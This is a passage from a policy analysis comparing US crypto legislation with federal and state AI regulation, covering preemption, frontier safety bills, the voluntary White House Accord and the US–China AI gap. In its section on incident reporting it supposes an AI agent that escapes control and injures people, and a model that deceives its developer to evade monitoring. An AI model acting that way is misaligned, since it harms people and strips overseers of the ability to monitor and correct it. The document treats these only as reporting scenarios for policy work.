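Gillibrand's switch is the clearest sign that the politics had changed more than the policy. In 2022 and again in 2023, she and Lummis had introduced a bill to divide crypto oversight between the SEC and CFTC. She also led the committee responsible for electing Democrats to the Senate. According to *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill* (Sledge, 2026), she was privately urging colleagues to advance CLARITY hours before she voted against it. Sledge attributes the switch to the scale of Trump's crypto profits, which made moderate Democrats reluctant to side publicly with the industry.

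Gallego and Alsobrooks also did not vote to advance the bill in September, though both had supported it in committee. Fairshake had even helped Gallego win his seat. Once the bill was clearly going to fall well short, a Democrat who voted yes would have drawn criticism from progressives and achieved nothing. That may explain some of the Democrats' unanimity. If so, the 49 to 50 result understates how many of them would have accepted a similar bill in a different year.

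### The sponsors' case, and where the bill stands

The best argument for CLARITY is that no federal agency fully supervises the exchanges where most Americans buy crypto, even after FTX's collapse. The Senate bill would require exchanges to register, protect customers' assets and meet cybersecurity standards. It would also limit how much new customers can put through crypto cash machines, which scammers often use. Half of the text came from the Senate Agriculture Committee under John Boozman, who had co-sponsored the bill that stalled after FTX failed.

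Sponsors also argued that only a statute would last. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said his agency was ready to write rules on the same subjects, but that Congress needed to "future proof" them. He was right, given how quickly the SEC had abandoned its previous leadership's policy. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, spoke more generally of "clear rules of the road" for families, small businesses and investors in the committee's *Chairman Scott, Senators Lummis, Tillis Release Market Structure Bill Text* (2026).

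The case is weaker on fundraising. The exemption would let a start-up raise up to $200 million from ordinary investors with fewer disclosures than a public company makes. Democrats also feared that companies would relabel their shares as tokens to escape securities law. Lummis replied that the bill already treated anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security" as a security, and accused Democrats of voting against closing the loophole they feared.

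As of December 2026, the bill can still pass, but only before this Congress ends on January 3. Lummis was still promoting it in mid-November, although Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought passage unlikely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and House Democrats are reportedly discussing a broader bill based on Representative Maxine Waters's proposed bill of rights for crypto investors. The industry may eventually get its statute, but with more conditions than were in the bill the Senate rejected in September.

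### Why the results differed

| | GENIUS Act | CLARITY Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Issuing dollar-backed tokens | Selling and trading most other tokens |
| Vote to begin Senate debate | 66 to 32, May 2025 | 49 to 50, September 2026 |
| House vote | 308 to 122 | 294 to 134 |
| Time until next congressional election | Almost 18 months | Seven weeks |
| Banks | Won a ban on issuers paying interest | Sought a ban on exchanges paying it, and were offered a partial one |
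| The president | Must report stablecoin holdings | Could not create or sponsor tokens for payment |
| State law | Displaces licensing, keeps most consumer protection | Displaces some securities rules and supervision of registered exchanges, keeps fraud enforcement |

GENIUS was a narrow bill that clearly benefited stablecoin companies, which wanted legal status and would hold safe reserves and undergo inspections to get it. Banks, their strongest potential opponents, got concessions. CLARITY affected exchanges, token founders, software developers, banks, state regulators and police. Its May draft also included a pilot program to reward cities for building housing, and the July version would have required financial regulators to set up laboratories for testing AI. Each addition may have won a supporter, but it also gave someone else a reason to bargain or object.

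The House votes are a problem for this explanation, because the same members considered both bills on the same day and gave the broad one nearly as much support. In the Senate, GENIUS met the objections that later stopped CLARITY, even though it was narrow. On May 8, 2025, senators refused by 48 to 49 to take it up, partly over Trump's crypto dealings. Its sponsors negotiated changes and won the next vote, 66 to 32, eleven days later.

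CLARITY's breadth probably hurt it mainly by causing delay. A House majority can pass a bill without settling every dispute, but in the Senate the sponsors needed Democratic votes and a text that banks and exchanges could both tolerate. By the time they had one, an election was close and Trump's income had made the ethics dispute much worse. After their first defeat, the sponsors of GENIUS had a year and a half until the next election, whereas CLARITY's sponsors had a few working days before senators left to campaign.

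Two bills are too few to prove this. A short, simple crypto bill might also have failed in September 2026, because Democrats objected to enriching the president regardless of the bill's other provisions. And CLARITY might have passed in late 2025 if the banks had settled sooner. Bill length, timing and the president's income all differed between the two votes, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

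### Could officials' AI investments cause the same trouble?

Some of these causes would apply to any contested bill. An AI bill that tried to cover safety, copyright, children and state law at once would invite as many objections as CLARITY did. The president's personal stake is much more specific to crypto. Anyone famous can cheaply create a token and sell it to the public within days, but no official can launch a frontier AI company as a sideline. An official's interest in AI would more often be shares, and a bill would have to raise their value a great deal to produce a comparable gain. If a favourable law made a $1 million holding worth 5 percent more, the owner would gain $50,000, whereas Trump reported roughly $630 million from his memecoin.

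A similar dispute over AI is still possible. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally stops executive officials from working on matters that affect their investments, but it exempts the president and vice president, and the government can waive it for others. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising it on both AI and crypto. Anthropic's share offering will make it easier for members of Congress and their families to own shares in a frontier developer directly. A large family stake in a private AI company or a data-centre business would resemble the crypto case more closely than ordinary shares would, especially if one clause of a bill clearly increased its value.

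Without a stake of that kind, a fight over officials' investments seems unlikely to stop an AI bill by itself. Senators who want to block the bill, or want concessions in exchange for their votes, could still demand an ethics clause. They could model it on the September text of CLARITY, which includes a permanent ban, compulsory sales or blind trusts, and enforcement by state attorneys general. Lummis says a sitting president accepted all of these terms.

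## Will a federal AI law replace state AI laws?

The GENIUS Act gave stablecoin issuers a federal licence and freed them from most state licensing, and the industry wanted both. Members of Congress have tried several times since 2025 to override state AI laws, but none of these attempts has become law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the first, which offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. Later drafts offered federal safety duties in exchange, and by December 2026 the three main frontier AI bills would all have left stronger state laws in force. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so the state laws will probably survive the next two years. President Trump can still veto a federal law that adds to them.

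### A floor, a ceiling and a moratorium

A federal minimum, or "floor," sets duties that apply everywhere and lets states demand more. Under the federal minimum wage, for example, employers must pay at least $7.25 an hour, and many states require much more. A federal ceiling also sets duties but forbids states to go beyond them. A moratorium forbids states to act and sets no federal duties.

Whether a federal law replaces state laws could greatly change how quickly developers must report safety incidents. Suppose a developer learns on March 1, 2027 that it lost control of an AI agent, which injured several people before engineers shut it down. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report the incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the state laws with a federal bill drafted in June 2026, which would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if people were still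 in imminent danger.

Suppose a second model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely but hurts nobody. The state laws treat this as a reportable incident, but the June draft did not. The table shows who would find out about each incident if that draft were the federal rule.

| Arrangement | New York's 72-hour rule | Agent that injured people | Model that deceived its developer |
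|---|---|---|---|
| State law only | In force | New York knows by March 4 | State report |
| Federal minimum | In force | New York knows by March 4, Washington by March 16 | State report |
| Federal ceiling | Displaced | Washington knows by March 16 | No report |
| Moratorium | Suspended | No report | No report |

A federal ceiling can be stricter in some respects than the state laws it displaces. The June draft would have required reports on some incidents that had injured nobody, while the state laws generally require them only after actual harm. But states could not have filled any gaps they found in the federal definition.

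### The moratorium that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but exempted laws that made AI easier to adopt. Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. The Senate's rules confine such bills to budget matters, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

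Members of both parties opposed the provision. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and helped lead the effort to strip the whole provision. The Senate removed it on July 1. Cruz also voted for removal once he had clearly lost, so the margin overstates how many senators rejected the idea. The vote still showed that later sponsors would need to offer something in return.

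Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that relied on threats instead. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose part of a $42 billion broadband programme.

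An executive order cannot cancel a state statute. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law forbids it, and Congress has passed no general AI law that a state law could conflict with. That mostly leaves the argument that state AI laws burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though other states produce nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

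The threats did not stop the states with the most important frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and by October 2026 Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The order may have discouraged legislators elsewhere from introducing bills, but there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

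The order also asked presidential advisers to propose a federal law. The White House published its framework in March 2026 and asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would have kept their general laws against fraud and harm to children, along with control over zoning and their own use of AI. The plan included no new regulatory bodies, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), so it offered little in return for the state safety laws it would displace.

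### Safety duties in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more balanced proposal, the Great American AI Act. It was a 269-page discussion draft, released for comment before they introduced a bill. Like California's SB 53, it would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

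The main addition was outside audits. Within a year of the law's passage, and every six months after that, a large developer would have had to hire a federally licensed private auditor, called an "independent verification organisation," to check whether it was obeying the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which currently gets $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

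In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and "preempt" certain others. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish between the two groups. A state attorney general could have enforced the federal version of these duties but not a stricter state version.

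The draft amounted to a moratorium on some state laws. It would have displaced California's requirement that AI developers of any size summarise their training data, and required transparency reports only from the largest developers. It would also have displaced part of a California law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, offering only voluntary standards instead.

General state laws, including consumer protection and product liability, would have survived, so the states suing OpenAI could have continued their lawsuits. The Future of Privacy Forum expected disputes over laws that regulate a finished product by requiring changes to how a company trains or tests the underlying model. Lawyers could argue either way about whether such a law regulates "development."

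Safety groups liked the draft's duties more than the preemption of state laws that came with them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), whose president, Brad Carson, also runs Public First Action, bought advertising in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

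The sponsors made concessions on July 23, when they introduced the frontier parts as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and dropped subjects such as AI-related layoffs. The new preemption clause covered only the catastrophic risks that the bill addressed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan later said that this had won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still opposed displacing state safeguards and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

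The bill set duties by size, measured over three years:

- **Large developers** had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would publish a framework and pay an outside auditor each year to check that they were following it.
- **Very large developers** had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion. A licensed organisation would also judge whether their precautions were good enough.

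"Good enough" meant that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Judges would make much the same comparison in an unfairness case under consumer law, but here a technical auditor would do it. The auditor would have reason to be careful, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

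The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also restored the duty to report a model that deceives its developer. It let the Commerce Department raise the size thresholds but not lower them, which would have mattered a great deal under a federal ceiling. If a cheaper training method let a small company build a dangerous model, only Congress could have brought that company under the law.

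In September, senators were discussing a larger deal that would combine new federal rules for AI developers with an override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a duty of care for developers. The draft would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should test the models, and they had published no text.

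None of this reached a vote before the election. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

### Bills that would leave stronger state laws alone

Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, sixteen days after the election. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Each would also set a federal minimum without overriding stronger state laws.

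| Bill | Who tests models | Main federal power | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | None so far |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Must approve an advanced model before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards and can block release | Celeste Maloy |

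The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would help close the gap in hacking law that the July attack on Hugging Face exposed. CAISI could also set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect ban fully automated AI development. Emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months later. If the president signed it in March 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until September 2028.

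The election is the obvious explanation for the shift away from preemption, although safety groups had been pressing Trahan since June. She may have lost Republican support because of the shift. Obernolte led the July bill with her, and two other Republicans joined them, but his name is not on the revised version. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

### The White House Accord

While Congress debated, Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, creating a voluntary process in which agencies review new frontier models before release. The government kept the terms confidential, and a coalition asked the president to release them in a letter that ARI (2026) published in September. Hashim and colleagues think the process already works rather like a licence, and that the MONITOR Act would put into law what the administration is doing informally.

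On September 29, technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Arnold & Porter on the order that introduced the term. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

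These deadlines are much shorter than any in the bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have given companies at least a year to complete their first audit. The Accord's auditors will start work a month before the first standards are due, and no federal law requires them to hold a licence or prove their independence.

The Accord's deadlines are voluntary, so a company that misses one does not break the law, though the FTC could still sue a company that falsely told the public it had an auditor. The Accord also does not replace any state law, so New York's reporting rules will take effect on January 1 as planned. Voluntary commitments can later become legal duties, as company safety frameworks did in California, but companies can also cite them as a reason for Congress not to act.

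### The case for one national rule

The White House framework called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon," with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Trump's adviser David Sacks blamed state legislatures for "bureaucratic hurdles" and wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America," according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

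The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted a single rule for a different reason, since they favoured regulation. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Trahan promising developers "a single, clear national standard to build on." Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

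Frontier developers still face only a small patchwork of state laws. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, and a company that reported every serious incident within 72 hours, and the most dangerous ones within 24, would meet all three states' deadlines. Companies would have much stronger grounds for complaint if several states required approval before release, as New York did for crypto.

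A federal agency can also consult classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, which a state cannot, and it could hire specialists whom few states could afford. These are good reasons to have a federal rule, but they don't justify preventing a state from asking for a report 12 days sooner.

### The case for state authority

Carson told Roll Call that the June draft takes the existing floor for state AI laws and "turns it into a federal ceiling." He called state legislators "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that "a national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." The June draft would probably have matched the state frontier laws on most points and exceeded them on audits, but it would have fallen short on training data, where California already had a law.

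Crypto's history provides another argument for keeping state AI laws. When the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, Oregon could still sue under its own securities law. Under a federal ceiling, a state would have no such law to use. The June draft would have let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules, "so the federal government isn't a single point of failure," in the words of Trahan's office. That would help if federal officials stopped suing, but not if they weakened the rules, for example by raising the size thresholds until few companies were covered.

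The three-year limit on preemption was a partial safeguard. The first audits could have come up to a year after enactment, so if preemption had started immediately, states might have spent one of the three years waiting to see whether the federal system worked.

### AI companies ask for rules

In July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier," a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed when it appeared, and the office of Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, later put the number above 1,300, including chief executives and chief scientists. Whitesides co-leads a bill that is a modest response to the statement. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can improve themselves.

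Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. In December, Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to keep people in control of AI, but Brockman also funds Leading the Future.

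Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Stigler's theory gives the charge some support, but a barrier to entry usually burdens newcomers at least as much as incumbents, and the bills written so far mostly burden incumbents. For example, the July version of the FRONTIER Act imposed all of its large-developer duties on a company the size of Anthropic and none on a developer with $40 million in revenue.

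The waiting period is harder to judge. If every leading company had to wait 90 days, their ranking might not change much, which would suit whoever is ahead. But the leader would also lose the most by waiting, since it has the strongest model to put to work. Amodei and his rivals may want a rule because no company can slow down alone without losing ground. A law can solve that collective problem even if the companies asking for it would profit. Amodei's plan would look more like regulatory capture if a later draft applied the testing and waiting rules to small developers too, or exempted companies already in the market.

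Crypto firms also asked for rules, but mostly ones that would let them do more. Coinbase petitioned the SEC because it wanted a legal way to trade tokens. AI developers can already release models almost anywhere in the country without permission, and some of their leaders are asking the government to restrict them.

### A Democratic majority and a presidential veto

Democrats will have about 56 Senate seats, counting the independents who vote with them. They would need four Republicans to end a filibuster and eleven to reach the 67 votes needed to override a veto. A strict AI bill could therefore pass both chambers and still be blocked by a veto.

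Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as an opening for lighter regulation, because the administration prefers it and members will have to write a bill the president can sign. The Cato Institute, which published the piece, generally favours less regulation. The White House may be less predictable than Londono suggests. It has pressed companies to hire auditors, and its own FTC chair is investigating them.

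When CLARITY failed, crypto firms kept the friendly guidance that Trump's SEC had given them. If a federal AI bill fails, state AI laws will stay in force, and California and New York can pass more. Companies that want preemption therefore have more to lose from delay than Democrats do. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though she thinks a federal standard could follow.

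Safety advocates who expect very capable AI within two years may be less patient. State laws provide no power to block a model's release, and if that power matters most, some Democrats might accept a narrow federal ceiling on state reporting rules in exchange for a federal power to block releases. The September Senate talks were heading towards such a deal. Supporters of preemption could also try again to add it to a bill that Congress must pass, such as the defence bill, but Democrats will control the drafting from January.

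### Why preemption was easier for crypto

Preemption in the GENIUS Act came with a national licence, which stablecoin issuers could not get from the states and which showed banks and shops that their tokens were legal. CLARITY would have made a comparable trade for exchanges, and it failed mainly for reasons unrelated to that trade.

A frontier developer gains much less from federal approval than a crypto company does. Customers already buy its products, and no state can refuse it a licence. Apart from a rule that also restrains its rivals, the main benefit Congress can offer is relief from state laws, which is what many senators and safety groups least want to give. The 2025 moratorium offered companies that relief and required nothing in return. The June 2026 draft required audits, but most of its other duties repeated existing state requirements, so opponents could reasonably ask why states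 should give up their laws for it.

Preemption would win support more easily if the federal rules did something that no state could. A regulator with access to classified information, expert staff and the power to stop a dangerous release would give states a reason to leave that part of AI regulation to the federal government. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating such a regulator, and its sponsors have not asked the states to give up any authority.

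## Could AI developers move away from strict rules, as crypto firms did?

A regulator can stop a dangerous AI release only if the developer is within its reach, and crypto firms often put themselves beyond regulators' reach. Miners shipped their machines out of China within months of a ban, and the exchange Binance served Americans for years without registering in the United States. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to leave, because it depends on enormous data centres, chips that the American government controls, and American customers. Even if no developer moved, strict rules could still let Chinese rivals catch up with American companies, whose lead is now short enough for a few months' delay to matter.

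### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add entries to the blockchain and earn new bitcoins for doing so. The network works equally well wherever the machines are, so miners go where electricity is cheap. In June 2021 the Chinese government ordered miners in the country to stop. China had 46 percent of the world's mining that April, according to K33's *China failed to ban bitcoin mining* (2022). The ban is close to a natural experiment, an event researchers did not arrange but can use to compare conditions before and after.

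The Bitcoin network's computing power bottomed out on June 27, 2021, and had almost fully recovered by December, when it was more than three times as high. Figures in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggest where the machines went. The American share rose from 21.8 percent in June to 35.4 percent in August and 37.8 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan had 18.1 percent in August, before power cuts and an internet shutdown drove some miners offline. China's reported share was zero in July and August, then 22.3 percent in September and 21.1 percent in January.

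China's sudden return is hard to believe. The Cambridge researchers get their locations from mining pools, groups of miners who share work and rewards, and pools can detect only where a miner's internet connection appears to come from. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a server in Frankfurt is counted as German. Germany and Ireland together accounted for about 5 percent of reported mining, although the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. They doubted that anyone could have built hidden sites on that scale in a month. They thought it more likely that many Chinese miners had never stopped, but had hidden behind foreign servers at first and later grown more confident. If so, the summer figures for other countries are too high.

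The total is more reliable because analysts estimate it from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, which a false location does not affect. Its fall in June shows that many machines switched off. China's share had also been shrinking for a year before the ban, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*, so the ban did not cause the whole decline.

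The ban drove much of the industry abroad within about six months but failed to end mining at home. Miners could move quickly because their equipment fits in shipping containers and they need no customers nearby. Others could stay because a small operation with its own power supply is easy to hide. AI developers need far larger sites, which outside researchers already find and measure using satellite images.

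### Binance and Tether

Exchanges could move even more easily than miners, since they needed little more than software and a country willing to host them. Binance started in China in 2017, left when the government closed exchanges there, and for years would not name a headquarters. In 2019 it opened a separate American exchange and said it would block Americans from the main one. Prosecutors said its staff then helped some of its largest American traders hide where they were, because their trading made the exchange more attractive to other users.

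The United States prosecuted Binance anyway, and in November 2023 the company pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and to failing to register as a money transmitter. It agreed to pay $4.3 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive (IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023)). He lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he surrendered (The Peak's *C ya, CZ*). Binance probably could not have kept its banks and large trading partners with a fugitive as chief executive.

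The case took about three years to reach a plea, and Binance had been serving Americans for longer than that. President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. So a government can generally enforce its laws against a foreign company that wants access to the country's customers and currency, but enforcement is slow and lasts only as long as officials support it.

Tether, which issues the biggest stablecoin, chose a milder kind of exit in response to Europe's crypto law, MiCA. The law requires stablecoin issuers to get authorisation in the European Union, and the largest must keep at least 60 percent of their reserves in bank deposits. Tether said it would not try to comply. Vixio's *Tether Cannot Survive EU Under MiCA* reports that Coinbase was the only major exchange to have removed the coin by December 30, 2024, when the rules took full effect, although Tether's critics had expected it to disappear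 from European exchanges.

The European Securities and Markets Authority then told national regulators to make exchanges comply by the end of March 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA statement on the provision of certain crypto-asset services* (2025). Binance ended ordinary trading in Tether for its European customers that month, though customers could still hold the coins. Tether had nothing to relocate, but it gave up part of a market, as Kraken had done in New York. The regulators secured compliance through exchanges that wanted to stay in Europe.

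### What a frontier developer would have to move

Binance's example suggests that a new address would not free an AI developer from the laws of countries where it sells. To escape American law completely, it would have to move or replace all of the following:

- Data centres. About 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an October 2026 estimate by a research group that tracks the industry. The largest single site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 14 times the capacity of Huawei's big centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Horinger alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026)).
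- Power. Horinger's computers draw about 170 megawatts, and the record for a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A new site needs a grid connection or its own power station. Developers can go from empty land to a working centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, but several generations of models may appear in that time.
- Chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes, and American export controls can restrict where they go. Smugglers do get round the controls. Epoch AI puts the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at about a third of that country's AI computing power. A company that hoped to sell to American banks could not openly build on smuggled chips.
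- Staff. Researchers would have to bring their families and get visas, and rivals in San Francisco would be glad to hire anyone who stayed.
- Customers and capital. American businesses would want a supplier that their own courts could reach. A developer that sells shares in New York also remains subject to American securities law wherever its offices are.

The developer might not own the computing power it needed to move. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*), and most frontier developers rent theirs. Renting makes a gradual move easier, because a company can put its next model on a foreign site without selling the old site, but it would still be renting mostly from American companies.

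Data centres may go abroad for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP. It called the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly constrain construction, while Gulf states offer energy and money. Voters who reject data centres could therefore push more computing abroad than a law on safety testing would.

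### Training in one country, selling in another

Training a model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. It produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that a company can copy to another country in hours. Serving the model to users also takes many chips, but they can be spread over many sites. A developer could therefore train in Abu Dhabi and sell in New York, or the reverse.

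Moving training abroad would do little to help a developer avoid a rule about sales. If Congress required approval before anyone offered a very capable model to Americans, a company that trained its model in the Gulf would need the same approval as one that trained in Texas. Paech recommends that governments make access to their markets conditional because this gives them influence over firms they cannot otherwise reach.

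A rule about training is easier to avoid by moving abroad than a rule about sales. If Congress limited how fast developers could increase their models' abilities, as the SAFE AI Act draft would allow, a company might train abroad and use the new model only inside its own laboratories. A sales rule would not apply because the model would have no customers. American officials would need to regulate the company itself or attach conditions to the chips. They have some experience with chip controls. The large data centre that OpenAI announced in Abu Dhabi in 2025 depended on American permission to export the processors.

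Restricting market access also works poorly against open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a Chinese company published a model that an American regulator had refused to approve, the regulator could order American cloud companies not to host it. But it could not easily stop people from running copies they already had, much as Europeans could keep the Tether they held.

### Losing the lead without anyone moving

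Opponents of strict rules have an argument even if no companies would leave. If American developers had to wait for approval while Chinese ones did not, the best models might soon be Chinese, and the United States would have neither the lead nor control over the risks. The strength of this argument depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are.

China's leading open-weight models have been catching up with the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40 percent less than a model that had been Anthropic's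 flagship until June, and ranked above it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement. It counts the days since a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the gap was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

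The gap also varies by skill. In July, American and British government testers gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry 2026) ranked another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as the strongest open model at hacking tasks. Less than three weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 81 percent on a hacking test where K3 had scored 33 percent, The Next Web reported, so the hacking gap may already be smaller.

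A lead of about three months is roughly as long as the waiting period Dario Amodei has proposed, and the kind of delay matters as much as its length. If a Chinese developer matched each American model 93 days after its release, a new law requiring a 60-day review before every release would shrink the lead to 33 days. The lead would stay there, because companies can build the next model while they wait. Amodei's proposal, a rule against using a new model to help build its successor, would slow development itself. If it slowed each generation by only 20 days, the 93-day lead would be gone after five generations.

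This arithmetic holds only if Chinese developers keep up their pace while American ones slow, which is doubtful. Some Chinese developers learn from American models, for instance by training on their answers, so a later American release could delay them too. Chinese developers are also short of chips and have less revenue. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Still, copying a result three months later takes less computing than finding it first.

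Chip policy could easily affect the US lead over China in AI more than a safety rule would. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. A government worried about losing the lead could adopt a safety rule that delays its own companies by a few weeks and refuse to sell the chips. Chinese developers also face rules, and have had to register public chatbots with the government since 2023.

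The argument about losing the lead is therefore a weak objection to audits and disclosure, which cause little delay, but a serious one to long or repeated waiting periods that only American companies have to observe.

### Europe's AI Act as a test

The European Union has gone further than the United States in regulating frontier developers by statute. Its AI Act regulates particular uses of AI according to their risk and places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It also covers providers outside the Union if they sell there or if European organisations use their systems' output, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. An American developer would therefore have to give up its European customers to avoid the Act.

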